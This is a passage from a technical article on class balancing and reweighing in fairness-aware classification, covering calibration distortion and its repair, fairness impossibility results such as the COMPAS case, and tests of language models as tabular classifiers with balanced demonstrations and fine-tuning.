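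Kamiran–Calders reweighing was not among the five methods, so this is only indirect evidence against it. Cruz and Hardt also tested only tabular data, not images or text, and ordinary training on tabular data can produce scores close to the best possible.

Requiring exact equality can reduce accuracy. Each threshold gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and equalized odds requires the same pair in both groups. If the scores are more informative for group A, group B may be unable to reach any of group A's pairs. The developer then has to make group A's decisions worse by deciding some of them at random. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a difference of 5 points between the groups made random decisions unnecessary.

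Separate thresholds also require knowing each person's group when making the decision, which may be impossible or illegal. Yang, Chang and Chen point out that laws against disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) rule out separate thresholds in many areas, including credit and employment. Balancing requires group labels only during training.

Another option is to search for better weights. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, started with sets of random weights between 0 and 2 for each cell, trained a model with each set, and repeatedly combined and altered the most successful sets. On eleven datasets, the search could give better trade-offs between fairness and performance than Kamiran–Calders weights, most often when the goal was demographic parity. The comparison may overstate the search's advantage,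 because they used test results to pick the best of many sets, while the Kamiran–Calders formula gives only one.

### Checking a balanced model

A narrower gap can come from helping one group, harming another or both, so a check has to start from the model that the developer would otherwise have used. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) likewise judges fairness methods by the harm they do relative to ordinary training as well as by the remaining gap. A developer can proceed as follows:

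1. Train one model with balancing and one without, and tune both with equal care.
2. Test both on the same people, in their natural proportions. Test sets with artificially equal cells hide the cost in accuracy and can make a model look fairer than it will be in use.
3. Count each group's false negatives and false positives before and after balancing, and express them both as rates and as numbers of people.
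4. If the gap has narrowed, divide any rise in the better-served group's error rate by the total narrowing. This gives the share of the improvement that came from harm.
5. Repeat the count for attributes that the weights ignored.
6. Find out how the outcome came to be recorded, and whether some groups' positives are more likely to be missing.

Balancing on one attribute can worsen bias on another. In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, weights based on neighbourhood deprivation made racial bias worse. Weights based on language created a new bias. The ratio of true positive rates for patients who did not speak English rose from 0.91 to 1.35, where 1 means equality.

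For the lender with three scores, the count would look like this. The last column assumes the model takes the group as an input.

| | No balancing | Class balancing | Kamiran–Calders reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A repayers refused (of 3,200) | 1,040 | 240 | 1,040 |
| Group A defaulters approved (of 4,800) | 1,440 | 2,640 | 1,440 |
| Group B repayers refused (of 400) | 340 | 140 | 140 |
| Group B defaulters approved (of 1,600) | 40 | 340 | 340 |
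| Overall accuracy | 71.4% | 66.4% | 70.4% |

Class balancing gives loans to 800 more repayers in group A and 200 more in group B, but also to 1,500 more defaulters, who may end up with debts they cannot pay. Reweighing changes decisions only in group B, where it gives loans to the same 200 repayers and to 300 more defaulters. If a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, both methods lose the lender money, and the loss from class balancing is five times as large.

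## What balancing does to predicted probabilities, and how to repair them

Balancing can preserve a model's ranking of applicants while making almost every predicted probability wrong. A lender that only approves or refuses applicants can compensate by moving the threshold. But a lender that sets interest rates, or a doctor who tells patients their risk, needs accurate probabilities.

### How large the distortion is

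Take 1,000 applicants with the same recorded features, of whom 400 repay. Their true probability of repaying, p, is 0.40. Downsampling keeps all the repayers and a share β of the defaulters (the same quantity as κ in the earlier formula for thresholds). For the lender, β is again 0.5625, so about 338 of the 600 defaulters remain. The model then sees 400 repayers among 738 people and learns a probability of 0.54. In general, it learns

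q = p / (p + β(1 − p))

An applicant at the overall base rate of 0.36 therefore gets a score of 0.50. With loss weighting, β is a defaulter's weight divided by a repayer's.

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = βq / (βq − q + 1)

For the applicants above, q is 0.542. The top of the fraction is 0.305 and the bottom is 0.763, which gives 0.40 again.

In log-odds, the change is the same for everyone:

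log-odds of q = log-odds of p − log β

The lender's balanced model adds 0.58 to every applicant's log-odds. Full class balancing adds the logarithm of the number of negatives per positive, so the shift grows as positives become rarer. If only one applicant in 100 repaid, the shift would be 4.6, and someone with a 1% chance of repaying would get a score of 50%.

If the lender applied the earlier break-even threshold of 0.86 to the balanced model's uncorrected scores, it would approve people whose true probability of repaying is as low as 0.77. On average, it would lose money on those whose true probability is between 0.77 and 0.86.

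### Evidence from medical prediction

Medical researchers often measure this distortion with the calibration intercept, the amount they must add to every predicted log-odds to make the average prediction match the observed rate. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average. If the formula is right, full class balancing should give an intercept of about log β.

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) report simulations that closely match the formula. They simulated 24 settings, which differed in sample size, number of predictors and how common the outcome was, 2,000 times each. Each time, they fitted logistic regression to the original data and to data balanced by downsampling, oversampling or SMOTE, which creates synthetic positives by interpolating between real ones. Without balancing,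 the median intercepts were close to zero. With balancing, they were −4.5 or lower when 1% of people had the outcome (the formula gives −4.6), −2.1 or lower at 10% (−2.2), and −0.7 or lower at 30% (−0.8).

The same team also studied 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant. Balancing did not improve the ranking of patients. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case scores above a benign one, was between 0.79 and 0.80 with every method. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary logistic regression detected only 31% of the cancers. Lowering its threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, raised detection to about the same level as balancing did, between 69% and 75%, without distorting the probabilities.

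Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, extended the test to ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients and eight types of model, many of them from published studies. They changed only the class balance of the training data, to 1:1. Balancing lowered the AUC by 0.01 or less on average. It raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080.

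Their intercepts make it possible to check the formula on real patients. The table compares the two for six of the tasks.

| Task | Model | Share of positives | Formula | Downsampling | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Pima women | Logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 |
| Diabetes, US survey | Neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
| Coronary artery disease | Logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
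| Undiagnosed diabetes | Boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 |
| Death within 48 hours, intensive care | Boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 |
| Survival of sepsis | Boosted trees | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.54 | +2.53 |

The sign changes for sepsis because survival is the common class, so balancing makes survival look less likely than it is. The match is looser in some other tasks. For weekly hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes, the formula gives −2.24, but boosted trees had an intercept of about −1.0. For cardiovascular death, even the model trained on the original data had an intercept of −3.30, so we can learn little about balancing from that comparison.

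### Why some tree models barely react to weights

With boosted trees, oversampling shifted the predicted probabilities of death in intensive care far less than the formula implies, but it shifted those of sepsis survival by the full amount. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets and found a similar difference between downsampling and weighting.

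Liu measured expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into ten bins of equal width, compares the mean prediction in each bin with the share of positives there, and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share of positives in b − mean prediction in b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b. An ECE of 0.05 means that predictions are off by 5 points on average.

| Dataset | Negatives per positive | No balancing | Class weights | Oversampling | Downsampling |
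|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.9 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.117 | 0.151 |
| Credit | 2.3 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.181 |
| Speech sounds | 2.4 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.079 |
| Census income | 3.2 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.123 |
| Yeast | 70.1 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.395 |
| Mean | | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.186 |

Class weights and downsampling shift predicted probabilities equally when a model cannot fit every example. Liu's conclusion that the harm comes from altering the training data, not from rebalancing the loss, therefore does not hold for every model. A better explanation for Liu's result is that the trees could fit nearly every example.

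A decision tree splits the training data into smaller sets, called leaves. For a new case, it predicts the share of positives in the leaf where the case lands. A leaf with three repayers and seven defaulters predicts 0.30. If each repayer counts 1.78 times as much as a defaulter, the same leaf predicts 0.43. But Liu's random forests kept splitting until each leaf contained only one class. Such a leaf predicts 0 or 1 whatever the weights are, so the weights can affect only where the tree splits. Downsampling still has a strong effect because it removes defaulters, and new applicants who would have landed in a defaulter's leaf may now land in a repayer's. In logistic regression, the weights change the constant term directly, which shifts every prediction.

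Andersen and colleagues' results support this explanation. With a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, oversampling barely changed the Brier score, from 0.016 to 0.017, while downsampling raised it to 0.118. With logistic regression for coronary artery disease, oversampling raised it from 0.089 to 0.201, almost as much as downsampling (0.212). The sepsis model used boosted trees but had only three features (age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes) for 110,204 admissions. Many patients who died had the same record as patients who survived, so no tree could separate them, and oversampling had its full effect. Using trees therefore doesn't guarantee that weights are harmless.

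Liu attributes the error of 0.395 on the yeast data mainly to too little training data. The dataset has only 34 positives, so each downsampled training set had about 50 rows. As a check, Liu trained a random forest on a random subsample of the same size and got almost the same error, 0.397. But this subsample was also balanced, so the comparison does not separate the effect of having few rows from the effect of balancing.

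Balancing alone could account for nearly all of the error. A balanced model that found no useful features would give everyone a score of 0.5 when the true rate is 1.4%, for an error of 0.486, regardless of how many rows it was trained on. If the scores were too high throughout, an error of 0.395 implies an average score of about 0.41, and the correction formula turns a score of 0.41 into 0.01. A better test would be to apply the correction to the downsampled model and measure the remaining error. Training on 50 rows in their natural proportions would not work, because most such samples would contain one positive or none. On the census data, each downsampled training set still had about 3,000 rows, but the error rose from 0.022 to 0.123, so balancing can greatly increase the error even without a severe shortage of data.

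### Three ways to repair the probabilities

The analytic correction (the formula above) needs only β, and it is exact if the model has correctly learned the probabilities in the balanced data. The other two common repairs, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fit a correction to held-out data with the original class proportions.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that has the model's score as its only input:

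log-odds of p = a + b × q

John Platt designed it for an older type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, proved that it cannot fully repair a downsampled model that is otherwise perfect. Such a model needs the log-odds of q plus a constant, and log-odds are not a straight-line function of q. The difference is small for middling scores, but log-odds climb steeply as q approaches 1. In their simulations, Platt scaling therefore gave far too low a probability to the cases most likely to be positive. The remedy is to use the log-odds of the score as the input:

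log-odds of p = a + b × log-odds of q

With a = log β and b = 1, this is the analytic correction. Fitting a and b to data can also correct some of the model's other errors.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the held-out cases by score and merges neighbours into groups until the observed rate never falls as the score rises. The result is a step function that can take almost any rising shape, but placing the steps accurately takes a lot of data.

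Phelps and colleagues compared these repairs on simulated data with known probabilities. The table shows their results for an outcome with a base rate of 2.1%, when 100,000 cases were available for learning the correction. Each entry is the root mean square error of the corrected probabilities, in percentage points.

| Repair | Perfect model | Scores too close to 0.5 | Scores too close to 0 or 1 | Random errors |
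|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic correction | 0.00 | 1.30 | 5.69 | 0.54 |
| Platt scaling | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Flexible curve on log-odds | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The analytic correction does badly when the model has a systematic error of its own, because it corrects only for the sampling. Ordinary Platt scaling works best when scores are too close to 0.5, a common fault of random forests. Isotonic regression's error is equally large in the first three cases because it uses only the order of the scores, which those faults do not change. The flexible curve replaces the straight line in the log-odds version of Platt scaling with a smooth curve, and is the safest choice when the developer does not know what is wrong with the model.

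One test used real forest cover data with 7% positives and a neural network trained on a tenth of the negatives. Both log-odds versions had the lowest total cross-entropy on the test data, at 493, compared with 500 for the analytic correction, 519 for isotonic regression and 523 for ordinary Platt scaling.

The analytic correction works poorly for random forests. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford predicted wildfires in a region of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training examples were fires. They varied the share of negatives kept and the number of features each tree could consider at a split. If the correction had worked, neither choice would have changed the predicted number of fires much, but the highest estimate was more than 40% above the lowest.

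Part of the reason is that the correction magnifies small differences between high scores. When trees can choose from more features, they are more alike and the forest's scores are more extreme. In a simulation with β = 0.03, the highest score was 0.984 with ten features per split and 0.952 with two, and correction changed these to 0.65 and 0.37. The trees in the simulation also overestimated the rare class, by up to 23% on average, and the correction does not remove that error. The overestimate did not appear consistently in other tests, so Phelps and colleagues recommend learning the correction from data instead of assuming a fixed bias.

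The analytic correction also failed after SMOTE. In Liu's tests with boosted trees, it raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu argues that synthetic cases change what the positives look like as well as how common they are, so no formula based on class sizes alone can undo the effect.

To learn a correction, the developer has to set aside data that could otherwise train the model. Liu held out 30% of the training data. Across both types of model, Platt scaling after SMOTE reduced the ECE from 0.061 to 0.021, but the AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.848. Liu calls this loss negligible because ordinary training had an AUC of 0.850, but the repair still cancelled SMOTE's improvement in ranking. Liu did not test Platt scaling or isotonic regression on the downsampled models, where balancing damaged calibration the most.

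For logistic regression, Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used a much simpler repair, re-estimating only the constant term on the original training data. This brought the median calibration intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except for a model with 24 predictors and only about 50 cases after downsampling. They argue that balancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if it improves the ranking, which it did not do in their tests. However, balancing can help image and text models that neglect a rare cell by improving what they learn about it.

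### Why recalibrating by group can undo a fairness gain

Class balancing shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so the same correction works for all groups. If the lender applies this correction and moves its threshold from 0.50 to 0.36, every decision stays the same.

Kamiran–Calders reweighing creates a harder problem because its shift depends on the group. If the lender's model takes the group as an input, the shifts of −0.17 for group A and +0.81 for group B change the probabilities in the three-score example as follows:

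| True probability | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

After reweighing, an applicant in group B with a score of 0.60 has a 40% chance of repaying. Recalibrating each group separately would restore the original probabilities. But if the lender kept its threshold at 0.5, it would reject the 500 applicants in group B with a true probability of 0.4. Group A's true positive rate would stay at 67.5%, but group B's would drop from 65% back to 15%, because its gain from reweighing came from the distorted probabilities.

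One correction for both groups combined does not solve this. Isotonic regression on the lender's pooled data would assign a probability of about 0.58 both to group A's applicants with a true probability of 0.6 and to group B's with a true probability of 0.4. Both sets of applicants would still pass the threshold, so the decisions would not change. The scores would also match the observed rate for the pooled population, so a developer who checks only overall calibration would miss that they overstate the chances of these 500 group B applicants by 18 percentage points.

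If the model does not take the group as an input, recalibrating by group may not restore each person's original probability. It still returns each group's average score to that group's base rate, which works against the reweighing.

Checking calibration by group requires some care when a group is small. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) explains that measures such as ECE average absolute errors, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the expected absolute error in a bin is about 0.8 times the standard error of the observed rate. For applicants with a true probability of 0.4, that is 2.8 percentage points in a bin of 200 people from group A and 8.7 in a bin of 20 people from group B. A model that is perfectly calibrated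 for both groups would therefore look about three times as badly calibrated for group B.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose several corrections for this bias. The correction that removed the most bias shrinks every estimated error on the curve by the same factor, chosen so that true errors of the reduced size, plus chance variation, would produce the observed average. It worked best where the bias was large, but could slightly increase the typical error where the bias was small.

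### Calibration and equal error rates

No choice of weights can avoid this conflict in general. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for positives in both groups, and the same average score for negatives in both groups.

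The argument is short. Let μ be a group's base rate, s the average score of its positives and t the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

μ × s + (1 − μ) × t = μ

which rearranges to

t = (1 − s) × μ / (1 − μ)

If s and t are the same in both groups but μ is not, the equation can hold for both only when s = 1 and t = 0, meaning the score is always right. The lender's original model is imperfect but calibrated in both groups, and its average score for repayers is 0.51 in group A and 0.33 in group B.

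Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Their result is about average scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related one about decisions at a threshold. In any group, the false positive rate (FPR), the true positive rate (TPR) and the precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) satisfy

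FPR = [μ / (1 − μ)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

Two groups with the same precision but different base rates cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates, unless precision is perfect or the model makes no correct positive predictions. At a threshold of 0.5, 60% of the lender's approved applicants in each group repay. Equal true positive rates would then require group A's false positive rate to be 2.67 times group B's.

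Chouldechova applied the formula to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that defendants will reoffend. In records from 6,150 people in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. ProPublica had called the tool biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that its precision was equal for both groups. Both observations were correct. Because the groups' base rates differed so much, a tool with equal precision for both had to have unequal error rates.

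Calibration does not guarantee equal precision at a threshold, because one group may have more members far above it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) uses this to show that a calibrated score can sometimes lead to equal error rates at one common threshold. The decisions must have equal error rates, and in each group approved applicants must repay at least as often as the threshold requires, while refused applicants must repay less often. The developer can then score each applicant by the repayment rate of people in the same group who received the same decision. The paper's method searches for the most accurate score that meets these conditions. On the COMPAS data, it removed the difference in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

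Whether this works depends on how informative the features are. At a threshold of 0.5, at least half of the lender's approved applicants in group B would have to repay. Since group B's odds of repayment are 0.25, its true positive rate would have to be at least four times its false positive rate. Equal error rates would require the same ratio in group A, so at least 73% of approved applicants there would have to repay. But no applicant in group A has a probability above 0.6, so the lender could satisfy both conditions only by refusing everyone, though better data could change that.

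A developer can also give up one of the error constraints. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, proved that calibration is compatible with a single constraint, such as equal false negative rates. But they showed that no method of achieving this does better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions. The model could then ignore useful information about randomly chosen patients or loan applicants.

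### When people need both a probability and a decision

These results limit what a single score can do, but a developer can produce probabilities and decisions in separate steps. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a procedure for clinical risk models that applies Platt scaling to each group, then searches for group thresholds that reduce the difference in error rates while keeping overall accuracy at no less than 96% of its original value. The thresholds change who gets treatment without changing the probabilities. A study of healthcare models by Pfohl and colleagues, reviewed in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also recommends choosing thresholds for a calibrated model over adding fairness terms to the training objective.

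A decision maker can use separate thresholds and still hold groups to the same standard. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) points out that separate thresholds can have the same effect as calibrating each group's scores and applying one threshold. On the lender's reweighed scores, for example, thresholds of 0.46 for group A and 0.69 for group B both correspond to a true repayment probability of 0.5. The lender has to convert thresholds to true probabilities to see whether they set the same standard.

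Where the law rules out group thresholds, the lender could train two models, a fairness-weighted one to decide who gets a loan and an unweighted one to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying. It would set interest rates using the unweighted model's probabilities. That model may need little extra work, since *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that a model with low prediction error is often already calibrated by group. The lender will sometimes approve one applicant and refuse another when the unweighted model gives both a 40% chance of repaying, and it should be ready to explain why.

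## Language models used as classifiers

A large language model predicts the next piece of text, called a token, from the text before it. To use one as a classifier, a developer describes the case in words, asks a question with a fixed set of answers, and reads the model's reply. For example, a lender could write one row of its records as "income is 32,000, years in current job is 4" and ask whether the applicant will repay. If the model's token probabilities are available, the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

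The model can answer without any of the lender's records because it learned a lot about jobs, loans and people during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text. The lender can then add its own records in two places, and it can balance the records in either place.

One method is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the lender's cases. Each record becomes a prompt followed by the right answer, and the loss is the cross-entropy on that answer. The lender can use all three balancing procedures by deleting records, repeating them or multiplying their loss by a weight. A lender that fine-tunes a closed model through a company's online service may not be able to change the loss, but it still chooses which records to upload.

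Balancing can also be applied to the demonstrations in a prompt, which are labelled examples placed before the new case. Demonstrations don't change the model's parameters, and a prompt typically holds a few dozen at most. With 16 demonstrations, joint balancing means using four from each cell. If the lender instead drew 16 of its 10,000 records at random, it would have a 52% chance of drawing no repayers from group B.

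### Why the counts explain less

The earlier calculations start from the counts in the training data. A logistic regression contains no information about group B before training, so it generally does not learn a link between group and repayment if the weighted data contain none. A language model already has associations from pretraining, for instance between sex and pay, and it can keep them after fine-tuning on balanced data that do not contain them. How much of an association remains depends on how strong it was, how many records contradict it and how long fine-tuning lasts.

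With unlimited records and training, the starting point would not matter, and class balancing would shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount as in any other flexible model. In practice, developers fine-tune for only a few passes over the data. One advantage of short training is that loss weights should still have an effect, as they did in BERT's first epochs.

The theory of reweighting applies less directly to demonstrations in a prompt. Doubling a repayer's weight in training doubles that person's term in the loss, from which the formula for the new threshold follows. Prompting doesn't minimise a loss, and there is no formula for the effect of adding a fifth repayer to the prompt.

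In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict high incomes in the Adult census data. They varied the share of positive demonstrations from 10% to 100%, separately for women and men. When the demonstrations were the people most similar to the new case, and of the same sex, more positives led to more positive predictions. With enough of them, women's rate of positive predictions overtook men's. When the demonstrations were random people, the same change had no clear effect on either group. The effect of adding positive demonstrations can therefore depend on how closely they resemble the new case, whereas loss weights do not depend on resemblance in this way.

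### GPT-3.5 on resampled data

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, ran an early test of balanced fine-tuning on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's main chat model at the time. They used the Adult data, German credit records and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants.

With no demonstrations, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 84.0% of high-income men but only 35.7% of high-income women, an equal-opportunity gap of 48.3 points. Leaving sex out of the prompt cut the gap to 27.3 points, although the remaining features often revealed a person's sex through family roles such as "husband" and "wife". With sex left in the prompt, adding fifty random demonstrations cut the gap to 27.1 points.

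Ordinary fine-tuning on the unbalanced training data reduced the gap far more, to 7.1 points, compared with 12.3 for a small neural network trained on the same task. This result is hard to explain if the unbalanced data are the only source of unfairness. A possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 started with a stronger link between sex and income than the records contain, so training on even unbalanced records would weaken that link.

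Liu and colleagues oversampled the smaller group or downsampled the larger one before fine-tuning. On the Adult data, the true positive rate after oversampling was 47.6% for women and 70.2% for men, a gap three times as large as after ordinary fine-tuning. On COMPAS, the gap between African American defendants and others was 14.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6 with oversampling and 14.4 with downsampling, but these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On German credit, oversampling reduced the gap from 14.1 points to 8.8, but GPT-3.5 was right only slightly more than half the time, and the gap varied by 5 to 9 points from run to run.

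They concluded that resampling works less reliably for language models than for conventional ones. A simpler explanation is that they resampled by group alone, which does not change the ideal decisions of a flexible classifier that knows the group, and the prompt named the group. Their conventional models barely responded either. On COMPAS, a random forest's gap went from 19.9 points to 18.4 with oversampling and 21.1 with downsampling. They did not test balancing group and label jointly, or Kamiran–Calders weights, on GPT-3.5.

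### Balanced demonstrations on six tasks

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (April 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on three datasets: Adult (48,842 people), COMPAS (6,172 defendants) and a credit card default dataset (30,000 customers). Each dataset has two sensitive attributes, which makes six tasks.

The study applied eight fairness methods to four kinds of conventional classifier. Three alter the training data, one changes the training procedure, two adjust finished predictions, and two combine several models. None is simply downsampling or loss weighting, so the study provides only indirect evidence about those interventions.

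On the other side were eight ways of choosing 16 demonstrations for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

- random demonstrations
- demonstrations with some labels deliberately flipped
- three fixed mixtures: half from the disadvantaged group and half with the favourable label (the balanced set), all from the disadvantaged group with half favourable, and all from that group with every label favourable
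- the same three mixtures, chosen by a search for demonstrations that gave fair and accurate results.

The balanced set is split evenly by group and evenly by label, but it need not contain equal numbers of the four combinations of group and label, so the two could still be linked within the prompt.

The table shows the difference in positive prediction rates between the groups, in percentage points. The last column averages the eight conventional methods.

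| Task | No demonstrations | Random | Balanced | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 26.2 | 14.5 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| Adult, race | 21.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS, sex | 23.6 | 21.3 | 1.5 | 12.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 60.8 | 39.3 | 55.1 | 11.6 |
| Credit, sex | 8.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Credit, age | 1.8 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.5 |

Balanced demonstrations narrowed the gap on five of the six tasks, but randomly chosen ones did better on four. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including demonstrations at all, whatever their proportions.

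Balancing produced both its best result and one of its worst on COMPAS. For sex, it nearly closed the gap and left accuracy at 64%. For race, it removed less than a tenth of the gap and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Without any fairness method, the conventional classifiers had gaps of 28.4 points for sex and 28.7 for race, so the two attributes are about equally associated with reoffending in the records. GPT-4o-mini's gap was slightly smaller than theirs for sex but more than twice as large for race. Much of the race gap probably came from pretraining, and 16 demonstrations were not enough to counter it.

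The mixture with only favourable labels is another example of how little demonstrations resemble training data. A conventional classifier trained only on 16 people with high incomes would predict a high income for everyone. GPT-4o-mini, given 16 high-income women as demonstrations, was 79.7% accurate on the Adult data, slightly more accurate than with the balanced set (78.0%).

Averaged over all tasks, the conventional methods had parity gaps 48.3% smaller, equal-opportunity gaps 59.6% smaller, and accuracy 11.1% higher than the prompt-based methods. Li and colleagues found the conventional methods significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance.

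These averages understate how well the prompts can perform, because they include flipped labels, which nobody would choose for accuracy. A developer would pick the best method for the task, not the average one. On COMPAS by sex, the balanced set had a smaller parity gap than any of the eight conventional methods, the best of which reached 4.0 points. But the developer could not have predicted that this would happen for sex and not for race.

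### The same test on newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tasks with four stronger models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The conventional methods still did better on average, and significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons.

The results by race help in judging the effect of balancing specifically. Each entry below gives the figures with no demonstrations, random demonstrations and balanced demonstrations, in that order. Accuracies are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

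| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.4 / 82.7 / 79.7 | 76.7 / 74.1 / 78.5 | 16.3 / 14.1 / 17.4 | 21.9 / 18.9 / 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 / 84.2 / 83.1 | 79.7 / 77.1 / 78.4 | 19.3 / 12.5 / 14.0 | 9.8 / 11.7 / 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6 / 81.3 / 75.7 | 75.7 / 74.5 / 75.8 | 30.5 / 12.2 / 16.3 | 33.6 / 9.6 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4 / 81.9 / 74.5 | 75.8 / 74.1 / 75.7 | 14.9 / 13.0 / 16.3 | 16.5 / 13.9 / 6.9 |

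In every model, switching from random to balanced demonstrations lowered accuracy, raised balanced accuracy, narrowed the equal-opportunity gap and widened the parity gap. Class balancing tends to produce the same pattern in a conventional classifier, because it lowers the threshold for everyone. About a quarter of the people in the Adult data have high incomes, so balancing roughly doubles the share of positive demonstrations, and the models seem to predict "high income" more often as a result.

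If that is right, these models treat the proportions in the prompt partly as a hint about the base rate. The balanced set then has its effect mainly through its class proportions, with the usual loss of accuracy. GPT-4o-mini did not follow the pattern on the same task. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.4%, its balanced accuracy stayed at 74.1%, and both gaps widened. The evidence for the newer models also comes from a single dataset of 1990s census records, which are public and may have been in the pretraining text.

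None of these experiments includes the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The results for GPT-5 may not carry over to them, because the four models in the table differ considerably without demonstrations.

### How a balanced test set flatters a method

Earlier studies of demonstrations had reported better results. Li and colleagues noticed that several used test sets with equal numbers from each group and class. To measure the effect, they tested the same methods on 512 people from the Adult data in balanced proportions and on 512 drawn at random. In the random sample, the parity gap was 138% larger on average, the equal-opportunity gap 50%, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates 36%.

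The balanced set's parity gap by sex was 3.5 points on the balanced test and 13.2 points on the natural test.

A balanced test set, in which half of each group repays, understates the parity gap among the lender's applicants because it removes the difference in repayment rates between the groups. A perfect classifier would have a gap of 20 points on the applicants but no gap on the balanced test set. For the reweighed model in the three-score example, the gap would shrink from 15 points to 5.6.

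The equal-opportunity gap should behave differently because it compares only the repayers in each group. Adding or removing defaulters cannot change it, and neither can changing the number of repayers, provided they are a random sample. The detailed results partly fit this. The gap by sex averaged 9.3 points on the balanced tests and 8.9 on the natural ones, but the gap by race rose from 9.0 points to 17.2.

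Chance could account for some of that rise, because a natural sample of 512 contains few people from the smallest cell. For example, a natural sample of a lender's applicants would include about 20 repayers from group B. If the classifier accepted exactly 70% of repayers in both groups, the measured gap would still average 8.6 points by chance. In a balanced sample with 128 repayers from each group, it would average 4.6 points. The 138% figure is therefore a sound warning about parity, but the other two may partly reflect small samples.

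### Fine-tuning on altered data

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the full training sets, once with the original data and once after applying each of the three conventional methods that alter data.

The first method, correlation tuning, is closest to reweighing in its aim. It adjusts correlations in the data using the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Phi is 0.17 for the lender's groups and outcomes, and Kamiran–Calders weights would reduce it to zero. The second method, LTDD, removes the parts of each feature associated with the sensitive attribute. The third, FairMask, alters the information about the attribute itself.

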